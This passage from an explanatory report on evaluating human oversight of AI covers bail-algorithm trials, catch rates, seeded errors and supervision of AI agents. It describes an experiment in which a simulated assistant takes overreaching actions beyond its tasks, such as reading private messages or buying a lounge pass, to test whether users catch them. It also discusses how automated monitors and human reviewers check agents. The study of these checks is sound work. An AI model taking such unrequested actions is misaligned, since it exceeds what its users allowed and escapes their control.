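Suppose the AI reduces missed offenders from 15% to 13% of defendants and raises correct releases from 60% to 61%. Wrongful detentions then fall by one percentage point, so total error falls by three points. The table shows that this holds whatever the value of $Q$.

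| Share who would not offend, $Q$ | Wrongful detentions without and with AI | Total error without AI | Total error with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 5% and 4% | 20% | 17% |
| 75% | 15% and 14% | 30% | 27% |
| 85% | 25% and 24% | 40% | 37% |

These data can't show which row is true. $Q$ must be at least 61%, because 61% of people in the AI arm went free and didn't offend, and at most 85%, because 15% of people in the other arm went free and offended.

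The calculation so far treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If a wrongful detention is $\ell$ times as bad as a missed offender, the change in total harm is $(M_1 - M_0) - \ell(R_1 - R_0)$. In the example, both errors become rarer, so the AI helps at any value of $\ell$. When one error becomes rarer and the other more common, whether the AI helps depends on $\ell$, and a trial can't determine what $\ell$ should be.

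A trial needs many cases to measure the difference precisely. In the example, detecting the three-point improvement with 80% power would take about 9,200 defendants in each arm.

### The Dane County trial

The Dane County bail trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a simple points system based on a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. For example, according to Ben-Michael and colleagues, a pending charge adds three points to the raw score for new offences, and being 22 or younger adds two. The PSA gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new offence, another for the risk of missing a court date, and a flag for the risk of violence. The county uses a formula to turn these into a recommendation.

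In the trial reported in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), court staff calculated the scores for every eligible case from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 but printed them only if the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in order, and the software blocked printing for odd ones. Commissioner Jason Hanson, a judicial officer, presided over the great majority of hearings, which typically lasted three to seven minutes. He chose between cash bail and a *signature bond*, which lets a defendant go on a promise to return. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer also received the scores, and Hanson often asked them to explain why they disagreed with the recommendation. The trial therefore tested the effect of giving the scores to the whole courtroom.

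Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's first year. The table shows how often Hanson, or occasionally another commissioner, agreed with the PSA's recommendation.

| Commissioner's decision | PSA's recommendation | Scores not shown | Scores shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
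| Cash bail | Signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Agreement rose from 69.9% to 75.5%. The scores changed who got a signature bond but not the number, which was 705 in each arm.

Decisions made with the scores weren't measurably more accurate. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) gives the counts needed to calculate this. Without the scores, 211 of 943 defendants got a signature bond and committed a new offence, and 494 got one and did not. With the scores, the figures were 202 and 503 of 948. Releases followed by a new offence fell by 1.1 percentage points and correct releases rose by 0.7, so total error fell by 1.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.0 points lower to 5.5 points higher. Ben-Michael and colleagues (published version, 2025) used slightly revised outcomes and found total error unchanged.

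This interval is consistent with a substantial benefit, although they describe their estimates as relatively precise. Their data cover about 40% of the trial's cases, and even the full trial could have measured the change in total error only to within about five points.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the full trial. The scores moved decisions modestly towards the PSA's recommendations. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new offences, 45% got a signature bond when the scores were available and 58% when they were not. But 28% of all defendants in the arm with the scores had a new offence before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other arm. The arms also did not differ significantly in violent offences, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. The summary doesn't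 report total error, so the first year's data are still the best evidence on accuracy.

Danser and colleagues suggest two explanations, neither certain. The first is that the PSA didn't predict risk well in Dane County, because people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. This evidence also has a selective-labels problem, since it covers only people who spent at least a day out of jail before their case ended. If the riskiest high scorers stayed in jail, the PSA would look weaker than it is. The second explanation is that bail made little difference. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of the people arrested would misbehave after a signature bond but not after cash bail.

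Hanson had expected otherwise, telling the researchers that the PSA was the best tool he had and that he would be "astonished" if it had no effect on offending, court attendance or time in jail. The county stopped randomizing seven months before the interim report came out. A memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that from 3 January 2020 staff would print the scores for all eligible defendants in custody.

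### How the assumptions can fail

The argument for comparing total error requires $Q$ to be the same in both arms, so the scores must affect defendants only through the bail decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues say that the trial's design guarantees this by keeping defendants from knowing whether the judge saw the scores. But Greiner and colleagues report that Hanson usually mentioned the scores in front of the defendant when he announced his decision, and that if he forgot, a staff member often brought them up. Hearing a score mentioned once probably doesn't change what someone does over the following months, but the design didn't rule out such an effect.

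Supervision after release is a more serious concern. When Hanson referred a defendant for supervision, the referral usually didn't specify how strict it should be. The county's pretrial office then followed the PSA-based recommendation in the arm with the scores and used its own judgement in the other. The scores could therefore have affected offending even if they didn't change any bail decisions. Suppose the PSA-based supervision stopped two in every 100 defendants from offending. Missed offenders would fall by two points, correct releases would rise by two, and the formula would show a four-point improvement in the commissioner's accuracy. Researchers could avoid this by having the pretrial office choose supervision the same way in both arms.

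The arms may also have become too similar. Hanson thought that with practice he got better at guessing what the scores would have been in cases without them. Such contamination would make the scores look less useful than they are. To limit this, Ben-Michael and colleagues left out repeat arrests, because the commissioner might remember a defendant's earlier scores.

The outcome data must also be good enough to show who offended. The interim data left out arrests in other Wisconsin counties that never led to charges, so if someone with a signature bond was arrested there but never charged, the analysis would count the decision as a correct release. Such gaps tend to shrink the measured difference between the arms if they are equally common in both.

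"Released" and "jailed" are also simplifications. Some defendants with a signature bond stayed in jail for other reasons, such as an immigration hold, and some paid their cash bail and went home. In the 2020 counts, 238 defendants were given cash bail in cases decided without the scores, and 53 of them had a new offence. The formula doesn't use these outcomes because they followed cash bail, and we can't tell from them what the defendants would have done after a signature bond.

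A deeper problem is how to define an error. Ben-Michael and colleagues treat cash bail as correct if the defendant would offend after a signature bond, even if they would also offend after cash bail. If cash bail would stop only 5% of defendants from offending, most of these "correct" decisions prevent nothing. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, propose scoring decisions by what would happen under both options. This separates defendants into four groups: those who would offend only after a signature bond, only after cash bail, after either, or after neither. Nobody sees both outcomes for the same person, so this approach needs stronger assumptions.

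### Why the AI alone can only be bounded

No arm of the Dane County trial let the PSA decide, but researchers can compare its recommendation with the commissioner's decision in every case. Where the two agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the case doesn't affect the comparison. Where the commissioner gave a signature bond and the PSA recommended cash bail, the defendant's later behaviour shows which was right. Where the PSA recommended release and the commissioner set cash bail, it is unknown which was right. These cases made up 9.4% of the total when the commissioner did not have the scores and 7.4% when the commissioner did.

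Without the scores, people released against the PSA's recommendation were 20.7% of all defendants. If 30% of them went on to offend, about the rate for everyone released in the 2020 data, the PSA alone would have wrongly set bail for the 14.5% of defendants who didn't offend and correctly set it for the 6.2% who did. The table adds the unknown 9.4% under the two extreme assumptions.

| PSA alone compared with the unaided commissioner, in percentage points | If none of the 9.4% would offend | If all of them would |
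|---|---|---|
| Wrongful bail | +5.1 | +14.5 |
| Missed offenders | −6.2 | +3.2 |
| Total error | −1.1 | +17.7 |

Using the PSA alone would clearly lead to more wrongful bail, but its total error could be slightly lower or much higher. The range for total error is 18.8 points wide, twice the unknown share.

Random assignment can narrow this range. The PSA's recommendation is the same whether or not the commissioner sees it, so the people it would release are equally risky in both arms, apart from chance differences. The commissioner released more of them after seeing the scores, which left only 7.4% with unknown outcomes. Using the outcomes from that arm narrows the range to at most 14.8 points, even for the comparison with the unaided commissioner.

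The actual results resemble the example. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA alone would impose significantly more wrongful bail than the commissioner. For new offences, the PSA's total error was significantly higher among non-white defendants but not overall, and the commissioner was clearly better overall only if wrongful bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed offender. In their 2024 version, this threshold was 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent offences. The PSA was not clearly better at any ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 100. They say in their abstract that replacing the judge with the PSA gives worse performance. The results support this well for wrongful bail, but if both errors are weighted equally, it holds overall only for violent offences.

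Researchers can use this method to test a new AI on old cases without returning to court. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Llama 3 too would have imposed more wrongful bail than the commissioner, in every group of defendants. This is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable. Llama 3 also didn't see the police affidavit or hear the lawyers.

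The method works best for an AI that is stricter than the person. If the AI never releases anyone whom the judge would jail, no outcomes are missing and the comparison is exact. An AI meant to reduce jailing is much harder to test, because its value depends on how the people judges now jail would behave if released.

### The Utah trial

Imai, Shin and colleagues' paper uses data from a similar trial in four Utah counties, with 9,855 first arrests. Judges made the first bail decision from files, without a hearing, so defendants could not hear the scores. The researchers also assigned defendants rather than cases to trial arms, so anyone arrested again stayed in the same arm.

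The Utah judges were much stricter than Hanson, and the scores made them more lenient. The table applies Ben-Michael and colleagues' formula to the published counts and rearrest rates.

| Share of all defendants | Scores not shown | Scores shown | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 18.3% | 23.6% | +5.3 |
| Missed offenders | 2.2% | 3.0% | +0.8 |
| Correct releases | 16.2% | 20.6% | +4.4 |
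| Total error | Unknown | Unknown | −3.6 |

Total error fell by roughly 1.9 to 5.3 points (95% interval). On this measure the scores helped in Utah, unless a missed offender is more than about five times as bad as wrongful bail. But making strict judges more lenient lowers total error whenever fewer than half of the extra people released offend, so the improvement doesn't show that the scores helped judges tell who was dangerous. The judges also set monitoring conditions, which the scores may have influenced, so part of the change could come from supervision.

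Bounds on the error of the PSA alone would be nearly useless in Utah. Judges imposed cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7% of all cases without the scores and 46.1% with them, so the range for total error could be as much as 92 points wide.

Imai and colleagues therefore make a stronger assumption, that two defendants with equivalent files would be equally likely to offend if released, even when only one of them was. They obtained the files the judges used, including the arresting officer's account, and used a language model to turn the text into data they could adjust for. The assumption lets them estimate the results of decisions made by judges alone, by the PSA alone and by the two together, instead of only differences or bounds.

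The assumption is much more plausible in Utah than in Dane County, where the commissioner also saw the defendant and heard the lawyers. It still requires that chance explain why one of two similar defendants was released and the other was jailed. If the judge noticed a worrying detail that the language model's summary left out, the released defendant is a poor substitute for the jailed one. The method also provides little evidence about the kinds of defendants judges almost never release.

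### Comparing strict and lenient judges

A court with several judges may already have a natural experiment if it assigns cases to whichever judge is on duty. Strict and lenient judges then see similar defendants, and the lenient judges release some people their colleagues would jail, so those people's outcomes can be observed.

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues used this idea in the 2017 paper that named the selective labels problem. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants, and 12 of them offend. A lenient judge releases 90. An algorithm ranks those 90 by risk, and the researchers remove the 30 with the highest risk. The remaining 60 were all released, so their outcomes are known. If only nine of them offended, the algorithm's selection includes three fewer offenders than the strict judge's at the same release rate, and three more defendants who did not offend, so its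 total error is six points lower.

The ten people the lenient judge jailed stay jailed in the calculation, so it doesn't quite test the algorithm alone. Part of the algorithm's success may be due to the lenient judge, who might have known something about those ten that wasn't in the algorithm's data.

Differences in leniency between judges can also show how risky the people at the margin are. If a lenient judge releases 30 more people per 100 than a strict one and there are ten more offences, about a third of the extra people offended. This assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would. If instead one judge jails drunk drivers and the other jails shoplifters, the ten extra offences can't be attributed to the 30 extra people.

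In statistical terms, the judge is an *instrumental variable*, something that changes the decision by chance and affects the outcome only through that decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues list several studies that use judges this way, including those by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang. The last of these is closest to their own question because it compares judges with an algorithm in the cases where the judges overrode it.

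The main advantage of comparing judges is that years of ordinary court records may be enough, without a new trial. But the assumptions are harder to guarantee than in a trial that randomly assigns the AI's advice. A court may send serious cases to its most experienced judge. Lenient judges may order more drug tests or check-ins, which would directly affect offending. If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, comparing judges reveals nothing about those defendants. The method would hardly have been possible in Dane County because one commissioner heard nearly all the cases.

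### Finding out what would have happened

The most direct remedy is to release a random sample of the people a judge would otherwise jail. Suppose a judge wants to jail 250 of 1,000 defendants, and the court releases 50 of the 250, chosen at random. If 20 of the 50 offend, then about 40% of the 250 would have offended if released. Jailing all 250 would therefore wrongly detain about 150 people, or 15% of all defendants, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 18%. This method estimates the actual level of error, which the comparison between arms cannot do. It also shows how the AI alone would do, if the sample includes enough of the people the AI would release.

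Releasing a random sample of the defendants whom judges would detain requires few assumptions, but it exposes the public to people whom a judge considers dangerous. A court might allow it only for minor charges, and the result would then apply only to those charges. Lenders can more easily approve a random sample of the applications they would normally reject, because the lender bears most of the loss from a bad loan.

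Experts can also review cases with no known outcome. This often works well in medicine, because a scan or a clinician's notes may contain most of what reviewers need to identify a mistake. But a bail file doesn't show what a detained defendant would have done if released. A panel can say whether it would have released the defendant, but that only measures agreement between professionals, who may share the judge's misconceptions. Researchers can test the panel by mixing in files of people who were released and whose behaviour is known. If the experts can't tell which of those people offended, there is little reason to trust their judgments about the people who were detained.

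In some fields, researchers can get the missing outcomes by waiting. The MASAI mammography trial could count interval cancers, for example, because a missed cancer usually causes symptoms eventually. Waiting doesn't help as much with jailed defendants, because jail prevents most of the offences that would show whether the judge was right.

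## How can a trial measure whether overseers catch the AI's mistakes?

The easiest thing to count about an overseer is the *override rate*, the share of the AI's outputs that the overseer changes or rejects. Software can log it automatically, and nobody has to know the right answer to any case. But an override helps only if the AI was wrong, so a useful measure has to separate four results:

| | Overseer accepts | Overseer overrides |
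|---|---|---|
| AI is wrong | Missed error | Caught error |
| AI is right | Correct acceptance | Harmful override |

The *catch rate* is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the overseer overrides. The *harmful override rate* is the share of its correct outputs that the overseer overrides. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 100 of them wrong, and two overseers each override it 100 times.

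| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden, out of 100 | 80 | 10 |
| Right outputs overridden, out of 900 | 20 | 90 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 10% |
| Harmful override rate | 2% | 10% |
| Errors left in 1,000 decisions | 40 | 180 |

Overseers A and B override the AI equally often. The AI alone would leave 100 errors; A removes more than half of them, while B, who in effect picks outputs at random, nearly doubles them. Similarly, the Kenyan officers ignored nearly a quarter of the tool's red alerts, which could have looked like healthy scepticism if expert reviewers hadn't found the great majority of the alerts sound.

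When a task has more than two possible answers, an overseer can reject the AI's wrong answer and replace it with another wrong one. In these tasks, researchers should record separately whether the overseer noticed the error and whether they fixed it.

### Why natural errors are not enough

To calculate a catch rate, someone has to find the AI's errors, including the ones the overseer missed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies keep a record of defects in AI-generated work, noting whether each was found during review, after review or only once the product was in use. These records are easy to keep, but they leave out defects that nobody notices. If reviewers catch 30 of 60 defects, ten more are found later and 20 are never found, the catch rate calculated from the records will be 75%, but the true rate is 50%.

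Independent experts can avoid this problem by checking a random sample of outputs, but most of their work goes into confirming that the AI was right. If it errs on 4% of cases, they have to check about 1,250 outputs to find 50 errors. For a catch rate $p$ measured on $n$ errors, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a trial includes 50 errors and overseers catch 70% of them, the margin of error is 13 percentage points, so their true miss rate could be anywhere from 17% to 43%.

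A *seeded error* is a known mistake that researchers place among real AI outputs to see whether the overseer catches it. Using more seeded errors narrows the margin of error on the catch rate, to 4 percentage points with 500 errors. The margin narrows less if overseers differ a lot in skill. For example, if 20 overseers see 25 seeded errors each and the intracluster correlation is 0.05, the margin is about 6 points.

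Seeding errors helps most when a trial compares two conditions. Suppose a new screen layout lowers the catch rate from 70% to 60%. A trial with 50 natural errors in each arm has less than a one-in-five chance of detecting the drop, while one with 500 seeded errors in each arm has about a nine-in-ten chance. These figures don't allow for clustering.

### How to seed errors

Researchers start by choosing realistic mistakes to plant among the AI's outputs. The best source is the AI's own record, such as errors that experts found in earlier audits or during silent running, when the AI's outputs are recorded but not used. If the planted mistakes are easier to spot than natural ones, the trial will overestimate the share of mistakes that overseers catch.

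Two recent benchmarks give useful hints, although both test AI systems rather than people as reviewers of scientific papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) grades every planted error as subtle, clear or blatant, which allows a separate catch rate for each grade. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted something instead of inserting a mistake. People may well find omissions hard too. If a clinical AI mostly errs by leaving out warnings, a trial that plants wrong doses would overstate how well overseers catch the AI's mistakes.

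The researchers then plant errors in randomly chosen cases. They also need to score unaltered cases, because an overseer who rejects everything would catch every error. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* uses an unaltered copy of each paper to count false alarms, and spreads 12 errors over three other copies so that no copy has an unusual number. Someone should also check that each planted change is a mistake, because some turn out to be harmless and a few may correct an error the AI made.

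Next, researchers have to stop the seeded mistake before it takes effect. The software can hold a decision until the overseer has committed to it, record the answer and then restore the AI's original output. In a clinic, this would have to happen before the prescription prints. If the software can't restore the original output, it should block the seeded action. Where an overseer acts on advice at once, for example by reading it aloud to a patient, there may be no safe moment to step in, and researchers shouldn't seed dangerous errors there.

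An overseer who rejects a seeded output because of its clumsy wording hasn't caught the error. A trial can detect this by asking overseers to give a short reason or mark the part that is wrong. This request may itself make people look harder, so it is best to include it for clean cases too.

### Does seeding make people more alert?

The main objection to seeding errors is that people search better when there is more to find. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, even trained radiologists and airport security officers show this effect. Overseers who see seeded errors every day may therefore catch natural errors that they would otherwise miss, so the trial would overstate how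 well the check works without seeding.

Seeding errors can also change how often overseers make harmful overrides. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when threats are rare, baggage screeners find fewer threats, raise fewer false alarms and decide more quickly that a bag is safe. Seeding makes errors more common, so it could lead overseers to catch more errors but also spoil more good outputs.

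The most direct evidence comes from *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), in which students searched a screen for rare letters. The researchers sometimes inserted extra trials, called probes, that always contained a target. In one experiment with 32 students, probes made up a quarter of the trials in one block. The students found 75.6% of the real targets in that block and 68.0% in a block without probes. In another experiment, students looked for two letters, but only one ever appeared in a probe. They got better at finding that letter but not the other.

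The objection is right in principle, and a gain of nearly eight points is too large to ignore. But Becker and colleagues' probes doubled the share of trials with a target, from 20% to 40%. If an AI errs on 4% of cases and researchers seed errors in another 1%, the share rises only to 5%. At that rate, a trial needs 50,000 outputs to include 500 seeded errors. A large call centre handles that many quickly, but a small clinic might need years.

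Seeding errors may make overseers more alert and so raise their catch rate. If the true rate is 70% and seeding raises it by no more than about six points, 500 seeded errors still give a more accurate estimate than 50 natural ones. When a trial compares two arms with the same seeding, the extra alertness cancels out if it affects both equally, as would the effect of being observed.

Feedback may affect how readily overseers report mistakes. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes several studies in which people were more reluctant to report rare targets only when they were told after each response whether they had been right. Overseers at work seldom get such prompt feedback, so rarity may affect them less than it affects people in the laboratory. Researchers could avoid introducing feedback by correcting seeded errors without telling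 the overseers. The seeded errors might still make overseers more alert, though, because Becker and colleagues' last experiment suggests that probes work by making people expect more targets, and not through feedback alone.

Researchers can test whether seeding errors changes how well overseers catch natural ones. They can seed errors for only some overseers, chosen at random, and compare how many natural errors each group catches. Natural errors are scarce, so this would reveal only a large difference. If overseers are told about the seeding, the comparison would also include the effect of knowing they are being observed.

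It is best to keep seeding mistakes after the trial, because seeding is then part of the configuration and the catch rate measured in the trial is the one the organisation can expect. Airports already work roughly this way. Becker and colleagues describe Threat Image Projection, which many countries require. It inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag and tells screeners who spot it that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must attend more training. Seeding may improve detection only modestly, however. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

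### Changing the AI's quality instead

Researchers can also leave the outputs as they are and give different overseers AIs of different quality. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, did this with 181 professional recruiters, each hired to judge whether 44 job applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an OECD survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so the right answers were known. Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter an AI that was right about 85% of the time, one that was right about 75% of the time, a perfect one, or none. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. They first judged four applicants alone and eight with the AI, learning after each whether they were right. Then, without feedback, they judged the 32 applicants that counted.

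The table combines the published averages and estimated effects for recruiters who passed an attention check.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per applicant | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that a very good AI can lull people into "falling asleep at the wheel", and that a worse AI may produce better joint decisions. The first claim has fair support, since recruiters with the worse, 75% AI spent about 50% more time on each applicant and followed its advice less. The evidence for the second claim is much weaker. The one-point difference in correct decisions between the two imperfect AIs could easily be chance ($p \approx 0.5$). On a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence, the worse AI's advantage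 was 0.2 points, a borderline result ($p \approx 0.05$).

The same figures give a rough catch rate. If the AI is right on a share $a$ of cases, recruiters follow it on a share $F$ and they decide correctly on a share $Q$, then for yes-or-no decisions

$$Q - F = (1-a)(2c-1),$$

where $c$ is the catch rate. This gives about 52% with the 85% AI and 95% with the 75% AI. The harmful override rates come out at about 22% and 31%. The 95% is hard to believe, because unaided recruiters were right only 72% of the time. Recruiters who ignored the 75% AI altogether would also have agreed with it in about 61% of cases if their mistakes were unrelated to its own, yet the reported figure is 53%. The measurements may contain some error, so these rates are only rough.

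Even so, recruiters seem to have made more mistakes by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. By these figures, recruiters using the 85% AI rejected correct advice in about 18 of every 100 decisions and accepted wrong advice in about 7. They also rejected 15% of the perfect AI's recommendations, although they had been told it was more than 99% accurate. The 85% AI working alone would have been right about ten percentage points more often than the recruiters who used it, so a firm that cared only about correct decisions had no reason to install a less accurate AI.

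This design tests people on errors that real algorithms made, so researchers don't have to invent realistic ones. But because Dell'Acqua told recruiters how good their AI was, the experiment can't separate the effect of that information from the effect of seeing more mistakes. The design is also less suited than seeding to studying rare errors, since an AI that errs on 2% of cases would make, on average, fewer than one error in each recruiter's 32 applications.

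### When the AI acts by itself

An AI *agent* carries out a series of actions, such as answering a customer or changing a program, without waiting for a person to act on its advice. Its overseer has to approve steps in advance, interrupt the agent or check its work afterwards. The catch rate therefore has to account for when the overseer notices a mistake, because noticing a mistaken payment before it leaves the account is more useful than noticing it a week later.

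Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, most of them at one large company. The developers set limits before the AI agent started, planned the work with it, watched it as it ran and reviewed the results. A trial that plants errors only in finished work would not count the mistakes they had prevented earlier. Some developers also took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Planted bugs should therefore be ones the tests don't detect, so that the trial measures whether the developers catch them.

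People never see much of what AI agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and that people review about 50 of them. Planting errors among those 50 would measure how well the reviewers catch mistakes. To measure the monitors and reviewers together, a trial could plant errors in the agents' ordinary work. That catch rate could be very low even if the reviewers caught every error they saw.

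### Supervising a customer-service agent at Alibaba

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, report a large field experiment run in August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site in China, where remote workers answer customers' questions by text chat. Alibaba had built an agent on a large language model to deal with customers directly and handle standard problems. Chats about such problems, labeled "AI-eligible", made up 5.8% of the chats in the study, and people handled the rest from start to finish.

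Each chat that the agent handled had a designated worker who could watch it and take over. A monitoring algorithm also followed the chats and handed one to the worker, which is called *escalation*, when the problem was beyond the agent's abilities (technical escalation) or the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful (emotional escalation). Workers could also step in on their own judgement. A worker who took over then finished the chat.

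The experiment covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats. For the first two weeks of August, no workers had the AI agent. From 15 to 31 August, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised it on their AI-eligible chats and handled their other chats themselves. The other 345 workers handled all their chats themselves. Wang and colleagues compared how each group's results changed between the two periods.

| Effect of having the agent | AI-eligible chats | Other chats | All chats |
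|---|---|---|---|
| Length of chat | −15.5% | −1.8% | −3.1% |
| Customer rating, 1 to 5 | −0.41 | +0.09 | +0.06 (unclear) |
| Repeat contact within 7 days, in points | +2.3 (unclear) | +0.2 (unclear) | +0.3 (unclear) |

(Wang and colleagues give the first figure as 16.8%. That is the change in the logarithm of the length, which overstates a fall when converted directly to a percentage.)

The agent made chats faster, but customers liked them less. A modest rise in unsolved problems also seems quite possible. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent has little effect on repeat contacts, but the 95% interval for AI-eligible chats runs from a decrease of about 0.6 points to an increase of 5.2 points. When they repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day, the increase was statistically significant.

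The improvement in the other chats is a spillover, since the agent wasn't used in them. Workers who had the agent switched away from these chats less often and spent about six seconds less on other things during each one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent freed workers' attention for harder problems. Pay may have contributed too, because workers could earn a quality bonus on these chats, while their pay for AI-eligible chats depended on volume. The gain in ratings was small, but it applied to 94% of the chats, so its total effect outweighed the much larger loss on the rest. A trial that measured only the chats the agent handled would have missed this gain. A trial that randomized chats rather than workers would also have missed it, because each worker's attention would have shifted in both arms.

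Alibaba randomly assigned workers either to have a supervised agent or to work alone. The trial had no arm in which the agent worked without a supervisor, so it can't show what the supervisors added.

### Which chats did people rescue?

To study the supervisors, Wang and colleagues sorted the 11,069 chats the agent handled by whether and how each one reached a person. They then matched each chat to a similar one that a control worker handled, using 12 characteristics of the chat, customer and worker.

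| Type of chat | Share of the agent's chats | Length | Repeat contact, in points | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4 (unclear) | −0.01 (unclear) |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 (borderline) | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6 (unclear) | −0.86 |

Customers whose problem was too hard for the agent were about as satisfied as those who had a person throughout, though their chats took longer. After an emotional escalation, customers were much less satisfied and more likely to come back. Wang and colleagues conclude that people can make up for the agent's technical limits but are less effective once a customer is upset, and should step in earlier.

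This is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it, because nobody assigned the type of escalation at random. The emotional group consists of chats in which a customer became frustrated, while the matched chats include many customers who would have stayed calm whoever answered them. Matching on facts such as the topic and the customer's history can't fully correct for this difference, so the emotional group would probably have had lower ratings even with the best possible supervisor.

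The evidence that workers gave up on upset customers has a similar weakness. After taking over, workers sent an average of 8.9 messages in emotional escalations, compared with 10.0 in technical ones, and were less active in suggesting solutions. Their share of the exchanges was also smaller, at 43% compared with 65%. But emotional escalations came later in the chat, after the agent had already handled many of the exchanges, so the smaller share is little evidence that workers made less effort.

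Emotional escalations also explain less of the fall in ratings than the paper's emphasis on them suggests. If customers in all four groups were equally likely to leave a rating, about two-thirds of the fall came from chats in which no person stepped in. The customers in those chats weren't more likely to contact Taobao again, so the AI agent may have solved their problems in a way they disliked.

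For the same reason, the trial doesn't give a catch rate. To calculate one, experts would have to read a sample of the unescalated chats and decide which ones a good supervisor would have taken over. They would also have to read the chats that people took over, to find needless interruptions.

A further trial could test the advice to step in earlier by randomly varying how much frustration triggers an escalation. Comparing all the chats under each setting, including those that never escalate, would keep the groups comparable. The same company could also measure what supervision adds by randomly switching off workers' ability to step in unprompted while keeping the algorithm's escalations.

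### Approving an agent's actions one at a time

Some agents ask the user for permission before they act. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well this works. In the study, 113 people in the United States who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

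One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action. They approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw (40%), so their catch rate was 60%. They also denied about 6% of the necessary actions, which is their harmful override rate.

The 40% approval rate depends a good deal on which actions count as overreach. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant telephone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but few would mind. Excluding that call, the rate falls to 32%. Only seven let the assistant announce publicly that they were travelling.

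For a second group, an AI model approved eight of the necessary actions itself and passed the other ten actions to the person, including all seven that overreached. Overreach therefore made up 70% of the requests these people saw, compared with 39% in the first group. They approved 46% of the overreaching requests, slightly more than the first group did, though the difference could easily be chance. The visual-search experiments suggest that they should have caught more. Perhaps some assumed that the model had already filtered out the bad requests.

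People in a third group first wrote rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the assistant made a request. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions it asked about. Counting the actions their rules allowed automatically, 60% of the overreaching actions went ahead. When the assistant asked, participants approved 24 of the 56 overreaching actions that they had earlier said it should never take.

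Yan assigned people to the three groups at random but later added participants to the rule-writing group alone, so the part of the comparison that includes them isn't randomised. Among the original participants, the rule-writers still blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% interval 10 to 40), although that sample included only 16 rule-writers. The comparison can't show why, because the groups differed in when they made decisions and which requests they saw, as well as in whether they wrote rules.

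This was a randomised experiment but not a field trial. Participants earned $10 for about 11 minutes of work, and the assistant had no access to anyone's real money, messages or files, which may have made participants careless. But more than a third of the actions were overreaching, far more than people would tolerate from a real assistant, and this may have kept them alert. It is hard to say which effect was stronger, so the 40% is a poor forecast of what people approve in daily life.

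A company could better measure how often its users catch overreaching permission requests by planting a few among the real ones. These requests are unusually safe to plant because the software can record the user's answer and then discard the request, even if the user approved it.

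## When is it right to withhold the AI or the human check?

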